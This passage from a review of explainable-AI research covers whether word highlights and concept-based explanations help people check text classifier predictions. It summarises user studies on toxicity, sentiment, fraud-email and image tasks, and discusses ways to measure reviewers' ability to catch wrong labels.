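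The two right-hand columns matter most for verification. When the classifier was wrong, the top five words from Integrated Gradients led people to the true label for half of the news items, but in every other case the top five words did so for at most a third of the texts. Lu and colleagues count this in the methods' favour because the highlights reflect what went wrong inside the model. That is reasonable for a developer looking for the cause of known errors. But a reviewer doesn't know that the label is wrong, and accurate highlights on a wrong prediction show the evidence that pointed to the wrong answer.

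### Whether highlights expose wrong labels

Reviewers normally have the whole text in front of them, so a fair test of highlights needs a comparison group that sees the text and the model's label without highlights. Early research often lacked that comparison. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) note in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* that the developers of LIME had people use its highlights to choose the better of two text classifiers and to improve a classifier by deleting misleading words. No group did these tasks without highlights, so the benefit of highlights remained unknown. Alqaraawi and colleagues included a group without highlights in their own experiment, which had 64 participants and used an image classifier rather than a text classifier. Participants who saw highlighted example images correctly predicted the classifier's output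 on new images 60.7 percent of the time, a small gain in understanding over the 55.1 percent for those without highlights.

In *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) ran the comparison for toxic comments with 480 people in August 2018. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so they first asked 54 people to rate each comment. Participants then predicted what share of those raters had called the comment toxic, choosing among four ranges. The researchers deliberately included many comments that their classifier had misjudged. The classifier chose the correct range only 37.5 percent of the time, so participants couldn't do well just by agreeing with it.

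| What participants saw | Correct | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights, no label | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Label, no highlights | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Label and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Adding highlights to the label changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The study was designed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a five-point difference, so it could have missed a small benefit, but the results show no sign of one. Highlighting only the most toxic passage made no significant difference either, nor did marking words from a simple list of toxic terms.

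Highlights did change which mistakes people made. When no label was shown, they led participants to miss more toxic comments but to judge fewer harmless ones toxic. Carton and colleagues think people focused on the highlighted words and paid less attention to the rest. Their classifier highlighted little or nothing in comments it considered harmless, and participants who saw highlights tended to agree with it more often on those comments. They examined the highlighted evidence but didn't treat a lack of highlights as suspicious. Highlighting may therefore make it harder for a moderator to catch a toxic comment that contains no obvious insult.

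The clear benefit of highlights was speed. Seeing a label slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile it with their own opinion, and highlights removed the delay. The experiment differs from real moderation in that participants had no training, they saw comments without the surrounding conversation, and the highlights didn't vary in intensity. Carton and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty was predicting how other people would react to a rude phrase, and highlighting the phrase doesn't help with that.

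The outcome was much the same for sentiment, even though it has a clearer right answer. Bansal and colleagues gave people 50 beer or book reviews each, with about 100 people in each condition. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on 84 percent, roughly as often as people working alone, and used LIME to highlight the words supporting the predicted label. On beer reviews, people were right 82 percent of the time unassisted, 89 percent with the AI's label and confidence score, and 88 percent when highlights were added. Because the comparison group saw the confidence score, this is a tougher comparison than a label alone.

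The averages combine opposite effects. Highlights improved decisions when the AI was right, but on beer reviews they made decisions worse when the AI was wrong. On book reviews, highlights raised accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5 percent. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. If so, the highlights themselves may have contributed little to this gain.

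They also tried to counter over-reliance by highlighting evidence for both labels, so that praise at the start of a review wouldn't hide a complaint at the end. One version coloured words for the second label only when the AI was unsure, and people agreed with the AI less often in those cases. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, perhaps because doubting the AI is easier than working out the right answer. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases a researcher picked by hand didn't help accuracy either, though people liked the assistance more. On beer reviews, 70 percent of those who saw the hand-picked highlights rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57 percent of those who saw only its confidence.

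*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) later found an even sharper contrast between how people rated explanations and how well they performed. It tested 136 people on questions about a passage of text, with an AI that answered half of the questions correctly. Participants rated highlights from Integrated Gradients lowest for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the group that saw them had the highest average performance. Two groups without explanations also scored higher on average than the group that saw highlights chosen by people. The differences in performance between the groups were not statistically significant, so they are no reason to prefer highlights that people rate poorly. Across all participants, those who trusted the AI less tended to do better, partly because distrust helps when an AI is wrong half the time, as this one was. Pafla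 and colleagues suspect that people check whether highlights match their own idea of what is relevant and treat a match as confirmation that the answer is right.

These experiments used old classifiers. Carton and colleagues used a recurrent network, a design that has since fallen out of use for this task, and Bansal and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. A model's age affects the number and kind of errors it makes, but it doesn't obviously change how people respond to coloured words. RoBERTa is also still in use. Dhara and Sheth used it for their 2026 analysis of toxic comments, where it was 94 percent accurate on 4,000 test comments. That figure is high partly because most of the comments were harmless. The classifier missed 120 of the 316 toxic comments, and 118 of the 314 comments it labelled toxic were harmless.

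Dhara and Sheth found that when the classifier wrongly labelled a comment toxic, the score was often concentrated on a single trigger such as a swear word or a political term, as in a sarcastic remark about Hillary Clinton looking down on the "deplorable masses". When it missed a toxic comment, the scores were weak and spread thinly across the text. Reviewers could not safely treat a single dark word as a sign of a false alarm, because in the paper's SHAP example of a correctly labelled toxic comment, a few insulting words also accounted for most of the score. Dhara and Sheth chose individual cases to examine, and no reviewers took part, so nobody knows whether people could use these patterns. The pattern for missed comments looks especially hard to use, because a reviewer would also expect pale, even highlights on a harmless comment, and Carton and colleagues' participants rarely questioned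 those.

### When a few words are enough

Naveed and colleagues argue that word highlights suit tasks in which each label has its own vocabulary, such as sentiment or hate speech. They expect highlights to fail for fake reviews, because genuine and fake reviews use largely the same words. The crowd workers' ability to name the topic of a news item from five words supports the first claim. So does the toxic comment that Dhara and Sheth's classifier labelled correctly. It calls someone a moron and tells him to do his "damn job", so a reviewer who sees "moron" in its sentence has little left to check.

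Yet toxicity and sentiment are also the tasks on which highlights failed to make people more accurate overall. The two findings are consistent if highlighting mainly saves time. When a single insult determines the label, a person reading a short comment will see it anyway, and the highlight only helps them find it sooner, as in Carton and colleagues' experiment. But highlights may mislead them if the label depends on sarcasm, negation or something missing from the text.

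Highlights can improve accuracy when they direct people to something they can check elsewhere. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people AI-written answers about a fictional company, along with the source documents. Many of the answers contained planted errors. GPT-5, which had also written the answers, compared each sentence with the sources, and the display highlighted the sentences it judged wrong or unsupported. Participants then answered 78.1 percent of questions about the company correctly without highlights and 84.4 percent with them. The sample was small, although each participant worked through 80 answers.

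These highlights mark whole sentences that may be false, whereas word scores show what moved a classifier towards its label. Participants could also open the documents to find out whether a marked sentence was false, which a moderator with a single comment usually can't do. The benefit also depends on marking the right sentences. GPT-5 agreed with the correct labels on 96.5 percent of sentences, and people's accuracy was lower when Kamei and colleagues deliberately swapped its labels in a follow-up test.

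## Checking a prediction from concepts

A list of concepts gives the reviewer statements to check, such as "this email puts the recipient under time pressure". With some classifiers, the reviewer can also correct a wrong statement and see whether the label changes. This depends on where the concepts come from. Developers can build them into the classifier, search for them inside a classifier trained without them, or have a program find recurring patterns and name those afterwards.

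### A detector and a predictor

In a concept bottleneck model, a detector *g* scores each concept in the input *x*, and a predictor *f* turns the scores into the label *y*:

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The detector is usually a neural network, which is no easier to interpret than an ordinary classifier, but the predictor can be very simple. In Bogani and colleagues' fraud classifier, a neural network encodes the email, six small classifiers each detect one concept, and a logistic regression adds up the weights of the concepts found.

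Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this design, which had fallen behind ordinary neural networks in accuracy. It needs training examples that people have annotated with concepts as well as labels. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- **Independent training:** the predictor learns from the annotators' concepts, and the detector learns separately.
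- **Sequential training:** the detector learns first, and the predictor then learns from the detector's output, including its mistakes.
- **Joint training:** both learn at once, minimising the error in the label plus *λ* times the error in the concepts.

Restricting a model to named concepts reduced its accuracy somewhat on bird photos but not on knee X-rays. On photos of 200 bird species, the joint version misidentified 19.9 percent, the other two about 24 percent, and an ordinary network 17.5 percent. In grading arthritis from knee X-rays, all three versions were at least as accurate as the ordinary network.

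### An email with weights

Suppose a finance department sends this (invented) email:

> Subject: New mileage rates
>
> The new mileage rates apply immediately. Please open the attached form, fill it in and return it by the end of next month.
>
> Finance Team

An equally invented fraud classifier uses three concepts and detects all of them. Its predictor starts at −0.7 and adds these weights:

| Detected concept | Weight |
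|---|---|
| Time pressure | +1.6 |
| Request to open an attachment | +1.2 |
| Routine business tone | −1.1 |

The sum is −0.7 + 1.6 + 1.2 − 1.1 = 1.0. Logistic regression converts a sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ), which here gives 0.73. That is above 0.5, so the classifier labels the email fraudulent.

The reviewer finds no time pressure in the email. "Immediately" refers to the rates, and the recipient has weeks to return the form. Switching the concept off lowers the sum by 1.6 to −0.6, so the probability of fraud drops to 0.35 and the label changes to legitimate.

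Each weight has the same effect whatever other concepts are present. Detecting time pressure, for example, always multiplies the odds of fraud by *e*^1.6, or about five. In the earlier "not good" example, the word scores didn't show how the two words worked together. Here the predictor only adds the weights, so the concepts don't interact within it. The detector handles how "immediately" combines with the words around it. The reviewer can't see inside the detector but can compare its output with the email.

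Some detectors pass on a probability instead of a yes or no. If the detector had given time pressure a score of 0.6, the concept would have added 0.96 to the sum, and the probability of fraud would have been 0.59. A display that colours a box blue whenever the score exceeds 0.5 would look the same for a score of 0.6 as for a yes.

### Three checks

The reviewer can check this explanation in order:

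1. Is the concept present in the email?
2. Is its weight sensible?
3. Does changing it change the label?

For the first check, the reviewer needs a definition of the concept and has to read the text carefully. The check also covers the grey boxes, because the detector may have missed a concept. But the reviewer can't correct a concept that isn't on the list. For example, if the mileage form asked for bank details, this classifier would have no box for that request.

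For the second check, the reviewer needs to know something about the setting. A weight of +1.2 for attachments may be reasonable in general but too high for an office where people exchange forms all day. The weights also reflect correlations in the training data, which need not be causal. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which could help a model predict arthritis without causing it. Similarly, a routine business tone cuts the odds of fraud to a third in the invented classifier, but a fraudster can easily imitate that tone. Boxes that are only blue or grey, like those in Bogani and colleagues' study, show no weights, so the reviewer can only infer them by clicking the boxes and seeing whether the label changes.

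The third check shows which detection errors matter:

| Change | Sum | Probability of fraud | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.73 | Fraudulent |
| Time pressure off | −0.6 | 0.35 | Legitimate |
| Attachment request off | −0.2 | 0.45 | Legitimate |
| Business tone off | 2.1 | 0.89 | Fraudulent |

The label stays the same if the detector is wrong about the business tone, but changes if it is wrong about either of the other two concepts. When the list of concepts is long, a reviewer in a hurry could therefore start with the third check and read the email only for the concepts that decide the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which describes a benchmark for concept bottleneck models, similarly limits how many concepts a person may correct and chooses them by how strongly they affect the label.

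The same work distinguishes correcting a concept from editing the input to remove the concept. A reviewer could delete the sentence with "immediately" and run the classifier again. If the time-pressure box turned grey, the reviewer would know that this sentence had triggered it, which they couldn't learn by switching the box off by hand. But the edit might also change other concepts, so its effect on the label is harder to interpret.

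None of this proves that the mileage email is legitimate, since a fraudster could have sent the same text. As with the mailbox notice, the reviewer would have to check with the supposed sender.

### Who makes the corrections

Koh and colleagues tested corrections on the X-rays by replacing detected concepts with the values radiologists had recorded. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. With all ten replaced, the independently trained version did best, since its predictor had learned from the radiologists' values. One jointly trained model, trained with very little weight on concept accuracy, did slightly worse when given the correct concepts.

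*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports similar gains on everyday photos. In one example, the model labelled an image "barbershop" because it had mistakenly detected a sign with that word. Deleting that concept corrected the label. When a program adjusted concepts across a large test set, accuracy rose from 81.7 to 87.1 percent. The adjustments corrected 41 percent of the wrong predictions and changed fewer than 3 percent of the right ones.

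In both tests, the corrections came from stored annotations that listed which concepts belonged to each image. Human reviewers have to notice an error before they can correct it. In Bogani and colleagues' email task, participants changed 22 percent of wrongly detected concepts and 9 percent of correctly detected ones, and about a third of participants never changed any.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) let 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology change a model's concept values while diagnosing skin conditions from photos. They also had 104 lay people play blackjack with a model's advice, and some of them could change the concept values too. The changes often made the concept values more accurate but mostly did not improve the model's labels. The exception was a blackjack model that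 the researchers had deliberately made less accurate.

Most changes didn't affect the label. The dermatology experts made 93 changes, 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis, and the blackjack players made 243, 29 of which changed the suggested move. Furby and colleagues conclude that people and the models gave importance to different concepts. Participants couldn't have found this difference by checking a list of weights, because each model's predictor was a small neural network with no single weight per concept.

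Many participants seem to have used the controls to find out how the model worked. Furby and colleagues classified 45 of the experts' changes and 160 of the players' as adjustments of this kind rather than corrections of clear errors. This is a reasonable use of the third check, but it takes time. Of the participants who had the controls, only 7 of the 12 experts and 23 of the 52 players used them. The study is too small to show whether those who experimented made better decisions.

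### Looking for concepts inside a trained classifier

Most classifiers have no bottleneck. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) that measures how an ordinary neural network responds to a concept, without retraining it. They used it on images, but the steps are the same for emails:

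1. Collect emails that show the concept, such as time pressure, and a set of random emails.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the numbers that one of its layers produces for each email.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, **v**, points from "no time pressure" towards "time pressure".
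4. For each email labelled fraudulent, measure whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's fraud score.

The fourth step uses a gradient, like some word highlights, but asks about a direction inside the network instead of a word. If *h* is the fraud score as a function of the activations **a**, the sensitivity to the concept is

*S* = ∇*h*(**a**) · **v**

Suppose the layer has only two numbers, the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one email is (2, −1). Then *S* = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a little more time pressure would raise the fraud score. The TCAV score is the share of emails in the class for which *S* is positive. If *S* is positive for 170 of 200 fraudulent emails, the TCAV score is 0.85. Only the sign of *S* matters, so an email with *S* = 0.001 adds as much to the score as one with *S* = 0.4.

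Even a random set of examples produces a direction, so a direction may be meaningless. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random examples each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5.

The result is of limited use to someone reviewing a single email. The TCAV score describes a whole class. The sensitivity *S* is specific to one email, but it measures how the fraud score would respond to more time pressure, not whether the email contains any. An email with no deadline can have a high *S*. In the image-and-caption experiment where TCAV did much better than highlighted pixels, participants answered questions about a model's general behaviour, which is what the TCAV score measures.

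A reviewer also can't switch off a concept in such a network. Koh and colleagues point out that even if developers find a combination of activations that predicts a concept well, they don't know how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes. When Koh's team trained simple detectors on an ordinary network's activations, the average error on the bird concepts was 9 percent, compared with 3 percent for a bottleneck.

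A concept's name can also be misleading. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same network to compute two directions for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two photo collections. Most directions identified their concepts reasonably well in the collection they were computed from, but the average similarity between the two directions for a concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Two developers could therefore both use "chair" to explain a prediction and be measuring different things.

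Another risk is that the list leaves out the concept that matters most. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for this, which measures how much of the model's accuracy a set of concepts can account for:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (accuracy of the model − accuracy of guessing)

If a fraud classifier is right 92 percent of the time, guessing is right 50 percent of the time, and the best predictor that sees only the concept scores is right 80 percent of the time, completeness is (80 − 50)/(92 − 50), or about 0.71. Missing a single concept can lower completeness a lot. In Yeh and colleagues' example, a model outputs 1 if an odd number of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Someone who knows all the features can predict the output perfectly, but without one of them they can only guess, so completeness falls from 1 to 0.

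### Discovering concepts and naming them afterwards

Both methods so far need someone to choose the concepts in advance. Discovery methods look for patterns in a network's activations first, and the patterns are named later. *CRAFT*, a method for image classifiers, splits the activations into recurring components and shows people the image crops that activate each component most. For the class "chain saw", the components appear to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, a tree trunk and jeans, which someone listing concepts in advance would probably have left out.

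The components' names are guesses based on a handful of image crops. A component that seems to represent jeans might instead respond to blue fabric or to legs. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) tries to make such patterns easier to recognise by cutting images into whole objects and parts with a segmentation program.

For text, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built ECO-Concept, described in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*. The system starts with 20 random concepts, which compete for each word of a text. A concept's score is the total attention it gives to the words, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the label. ECO-Concept is therefore a concept bottleneck model, but it needs no annotated concepts. Training rewards concepts that respond to similar content in different texts and differ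 from one another.

The language model GPT-4o then receives the texts that activate a concept most, with the relevant words marked, and either summarises the concept in at most ten words or reports no common meaning. A smaller model uses only this summary to mark the matching words in new texts. If its marks differ from the classifier's attention, the summary describes the concept badly, and further training adjusts the concept to reduce the difference.

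ECO-Concept was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier on all seven datasets, but 3 to 8 of its 20 concepts, depending on the dataset, had no identifiable meaning. Training lowers the scores of these concepts, but a reviewer cannot check any that still contribute to a label.

People did find the concepts clearer than those of three other discovery methods. When they saw four highlighted texts, three of which illustrated the same concept, they picked out the odd one 70 to 90 percent of the time, where guessing would give 25 percent. Sun and colleagues also ran a forward simulation test with 24 people, using 20 beer reviews and 20 news items. Participants first labelled the texts without an explanation. They then saw one method's explanation and predicted the model's output:

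| Explanation | Beer reviews | News items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 70.8% |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 78.3% |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 83.3% |
| ECO-Concept | 98.3% | 86.7% |

(Concept-Shap and Cockatiel find concepts in a classifier after training, while ProtoTEx compares each text with typical examples that it has learned.)

The improvement over no explanation is large, but the condition without explanations always came first, so some of the improvement may come from seeing the texts a second time. The display also showed how much each concept contributed to each class, which strongly hints at the output. ECO-Concept's lead over Cockatiel is tiny. Three people judged each item, presumably giving 60 judgements per method on each dataset, so the lead is one judgement on the beer reviews and two on the news items. No group saw word highlights, so the test can't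 show whether concepts work better than highlights. It also didn't measure whether people detect errors, since a person can correctly predict a model's wrong output and still accept it.

### When plain examples work better

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) gave discovered concepts a much harder test in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* They generated pictures of two abstract animals made of blocks that differ in whether their legs point inwards or outwards. They also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the class, so that the network would learn to use them. Because they controlled every attribute, they could measure which ones influenced the network.

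The study included 192 of the 240 people recruited, excluding those who had misunderstood the task or copied their answers. Each person saw one kind of explanation and judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. One group saw the simplest explanation, a grid of pictures sorted by the network's output, from high confidence in one animal to high confidence in the other. Another group saw counterfactuals, in which a picture gradually changes until the network's output changes. The third group saw five discovered concepts, each illustrated by example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

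| Explanation | People | All attributes | Legs | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 71 | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Discovered concepts | 59 | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the concepts misled people. About four in five of those who saw them thought the background mattered, although it had no consistent effect on the network. More than half thought the legs didn't matter. Sixt and colleagues had predicted that the concepts would do worse, because a highlighted region can't separate attributes that occupy the same place, such as colour and shape. One participant complained that the highlighting always covered at least the whole animal, when it should have marked only the legs and spine if the legs were relevant.

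Text has overlapping properties too. If a discovered concept highlights "confirm your password today", it could stand for urgency, a request, a commanding tone or a mention of passwords. A name would narrow this down, but Sixt and colleagues' concepts had no names, so their result is weak evidence about a named list like the one for the mileage email. Their participants were also working out what a network uses in general rather than checking one prediction. Still, the concepts should have helped participants at least as much as the sorted pictures, which used only the network's outputs. A fraud team could make a similar display by sorting past emails by fraud score.

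### How many concepts, and how broad

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how many concepts people can handle. They showed 125 people photos with a list of concepts, and participants ticked the ones they could see. The screen used the ticks to score each of four possible scenes, and the highest-scoring scene counted as a prediction of the model's output. A comparison group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

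| Explanation | Visible concepts recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The researchers chose photos for which the correct ticks would always lead to the model's output. Someone who recognised every concept would have scored 100 percent, so the shortfall of more than a third came from mistakes in the first of the three checks. As a result, the concepts were hardly more useful than example images, which took less time.

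When participants could choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a maximum of 32. Even that seems too many for verification, because people given 32 concepts missed over 40 percent of those in the photo. The study doesn't show whether checking an email for 32 properties is easier or harder than checking a photo for 32 objects. Bogani and colleagues limited their fraud classifier to six concepts, partly because of these findings.

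A short list of concepts makes the first check manageable but leaves more out. None of the fraud classifier's six concepts covers a request for a password, although this is the most suspicious part of the mailbox notice in the first example. Adding concepts only helps if the detector can recognise them. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the labels they are supposed to explain. Their network recognised bathrooms more reliably than toilets, showers or bathtubs. The fraud classifier's trouble with attachment requests fits this pattern.

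Developers could shorten the list by making each concept broader. "Suspicious request" would cover passwords, attachments and bank details in a single concept, but deciding whether a request is suspicious is most of the reviewer's job, so the concept almost repeats the label. "Sets a deadline within 24 hours" is easy to check, but a classifier would need dozens of concepts that narrow. People seem to estimate a model's predictions best when the concepts fall between these extremes. For the mailbox notice, "asks for login details" is about the right breadth. It covers passwords, PINs and security codes, and the reviewer can confirm it by pointing to a sentence.

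## Measuring whether reviewers can verify

An explanation can be clear, popular and quick to read without helping anyone catch a wrong label. Researchers use at least six measures to judge explanations, and readers easily mistake a good result on one for a good result on another. A reviewer may need to check that the label is right, that the evidence is in the text, that the model used it, and that it is a good reason. The measures relate to those tasks very unevenly:

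| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Whether people like or trust the explanation | A persuasive explanation of a wrong label also gets high ratings |
| Forward simulation | Whether people can anticipate the model, which comes closest to knowing what it used | People guess correctly whenever the model does what they would do |
| Error detection | Whether people reject wrong labels | Someone who rejects every label scores 100 percent |
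| Team accuracy | How often the final decision is right | If the model is usually right, wrong labels barely affect the average |
| Time | How much effort a decision takes | Reviewers who have stopped checking are also fast |
| Confidence against correctness | Whether people know when they have verified something | People can be well aware of how little they can verify |

None of these directly tests whether people notice that the cited evidence is missing or a bad reason. A study has to measure that separately, for instance by having participants mark the concepts they think the detector got wrong.

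### Ratings and confidence

Ten people saw *PiMRef*'s explanations of phishing emails and rated them 4.7 out of 5 on average. Such ratings are useful to developers, since reviewers may ignore a display they dislike. But people can like an explanation because it convinces them, which is a problem when the label is wrong.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues studied this with nearly 1,000 people and four ways of explaining image classifiers. Participants found 60 percent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In a harder task, they saw four predictions for one image, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct prediction. They were right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. They still wanted explanations, and would switch to a model without them only if it was 6.2 to 10.9 percent more accurate.

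Asking people whether they understand an explanation has a similar weakness. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for medical predictions. The models were simple enough to read directly, so every explanation was faithful. Participants judged one statement about what the explanation showed and another about what it left open. For example, a chart of how much each measurement matters to the model overall leaves open how much that measurement mattered for one patient.

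People best understood the information shown on a map of how the prediction changes with two measurements (85 percent correct) and on the importance chart (68 percent). They did worse with counterfactuals, which give a change to the patient's data that would alter the prediction (53 percent), and with a description of the model's structure (50 percent). They were best at recognising what an explanation didn't tell them when it was a counterfactual, but even then only 39 percent answered correctly. With the map and the chart, people more often inferred something that wasn't shown.

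People who correctly answered questions about what the explanation showed were more confident than those who got them wrong. But when a question was about something the explanation left open, the people who misread the explanation were more confident than those who didn't. Similarly, a reviewer could correctly see that "password" pushed an email towards "fraudulent", then confidently but wrongly conclude that it would do so in any email.

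Fok and Weld note that explanations can raise people's average confidence without improving their decisions, so a study should compare confidence with correctness instead of reporting average confidence. One way is to use the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90 percent confidence scores 0.81, while one given with 60 percent confidence scores 0.36.

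### Predicting the model and deciding for oneself

Forward simulation sets people a different task from reviewing, although it looks more objective than ratings because each answer is right or wrong. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran both tasks with the same 24 photos of meals and the same simulated AI. The AI judged whether fat made up at least a given share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong on six photos.

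In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Some of them had no AI, some saw only its answer, and 65 saw its answer with explanations. Everyone who got explanations saw two kinds, one showing four plates that the AI classed as similar and the other listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
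|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI:** share who preferred this form | 62% | 38% |
| **Predicting the AI:** correct | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding about the fat:** share who preferred this form | 37% | 63% |
| **Deciding about the fat:** correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| **Deciding about the fat:** correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Nothing in the forward simulation results suggested that one form would be much better for catching errors. People's preferences reversed between the tasks, and when they made their own decisions, they preferred and trusted the form with which they missed more errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

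They think the difference comes from effort. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI from it, but someone making a decision can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. Participants who predicted the AI found the ingredient lists more demanding. Those who made decisions may have avoided that effort, and perhaps took a more demanding explanation as a sign of a more competent AI.

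Even asking people to think aloud may change the result. Eleven more people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that thinking aloud made participants examine the explanations more closely. Interviews can show how reviewers reason, but reviewers may reason less outside an interview.

Accuracy in the decision task was 46 percent without the AI, 68 percent with its answer alone and 74 percent with explanations. The AI itself was right on 75 percent of the photos, so people with explanations did no better on average than if they had accepted every answer.

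### Belief bias

People also bring their own expectations to a forward simulation test. Belief bias is the tendency to judge a statement by whether it fits one's beliefs instead of by its logic. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, illustrate it with two arguments. If all cats are animals and no animals can fly, then no cats can fly. If all birds are animals and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. Both are logically valid, but people more often call the second invalid because it clashes with what they know about birds.

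The same thing happens when people predict a classifier's output. If the classifier is usually right, they can predict its output well by working out the right answer and ignoring the explanation. In Sun and colleagues' test of ECO-Concept, participants matched the model's output on 81 percent of beer reviews before seeing any explanation.

To separate understanding from belief, González and colleagues used two models that answer questions about a passage. One usually answers well. They trained the other to follow a silly rule, which was to find the last word of the question and return its first occurrence in the passage. The 123 participants saw the ten words that mattered most according to either a plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, or saw no highlights, and had to predict the model's answer. They predicted it correctly this often:

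| Highlights | Sensible model | Silly-rule model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 16% |
| Plain gradient | 79% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 84% | 58% |

Both methods helped with both models, but the one that worked better for the sensible model worked worse for the model whose silly rule defied expectations. Without highlights, people predicted the true answer 48 percent of the time for the silly-rule model, even though they saw its real answer after every question.

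Forty-eight people used the highlights to pick the better of two models. When the weaker model followed a silly rule, they chose correctly 89 percent of the time with plain gradients and 95 percent with Integrated Gradients. When the weaker model was just mediocre, they still chose correctly 85 percent of the time with plain gradients, but only 52 percent with Integrated Gradients, which is about chance.

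Someone reviewing single predictions faces a similar problem, because almost any explanation will seem to confirm a wrong label that agrees with their first impression. A test should therefore include wrong labels that look right and correct labels that look wrong. González and colleagues also recommend clear instructions and enough time, since hurried people rely more on what they already believe. Invented subject matter can remove prior beliefs altogether, but it would be unsuitable for a study of how moderators use their knowledge of insults.

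### Right answers accepted, wrong answers rejected

Error detection and team accuracy avoid these problems by scoring the reviewer's own decisions. Let *p* be the share of the model's predictions that are correct, *a* the share of those that reviewers accept, and *r* the share of wrong predictions that they reject. The reviewers' overall accuracy is

*A* = *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

With two possible labels, this is also the team's accuracy.

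The formula shows how one experiment can support opposite conclusions. *HoT* (Highlighted Chain of Thought; Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and the places where the written reasoning used them. The model writes these marks as part of its response, and they do not measure how much each word affected the output. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, drawn from a pool in which half were wrong. One group saw the marks as coloured highlights, and the other saw the same responses without them.

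| | Highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (*a*) | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Wrong answers rejected (*r*) | 54.83% | 72.21% |
| Average time per answer | 47.26 seconds | 62.38 seconds |

Highlights gain 5.66 points on correct answers and lose 17.38 points on wrong ones. The two effects cancel out when

5.66 × *p* = 17.38 × (1 − *p*)

which gives *p* = 17.38 / 23.04, or about 0.754. Highlights raise overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 75 percent of the time and lower it otherwise. In a balanced test with *p* = 0.5, accuracy is 69.7 percent with highlights and 75.5 percent without. At *p* = 0.9 the order reverses, to 81.5 and 78.2 percent.

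The second comparison alone doesn't establish that highlights are better for accurate models. Out of 1,000 answers at *p* = 0.9, highlights reduce the number of correct answers that people reject from 191 to 140, but raise the number of wrong answers they accept from 28 to 45. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, highlights do more harm than good. A person who accepted all 1,000 answers without reading them would be right 90 percent of the time, more often than either group.

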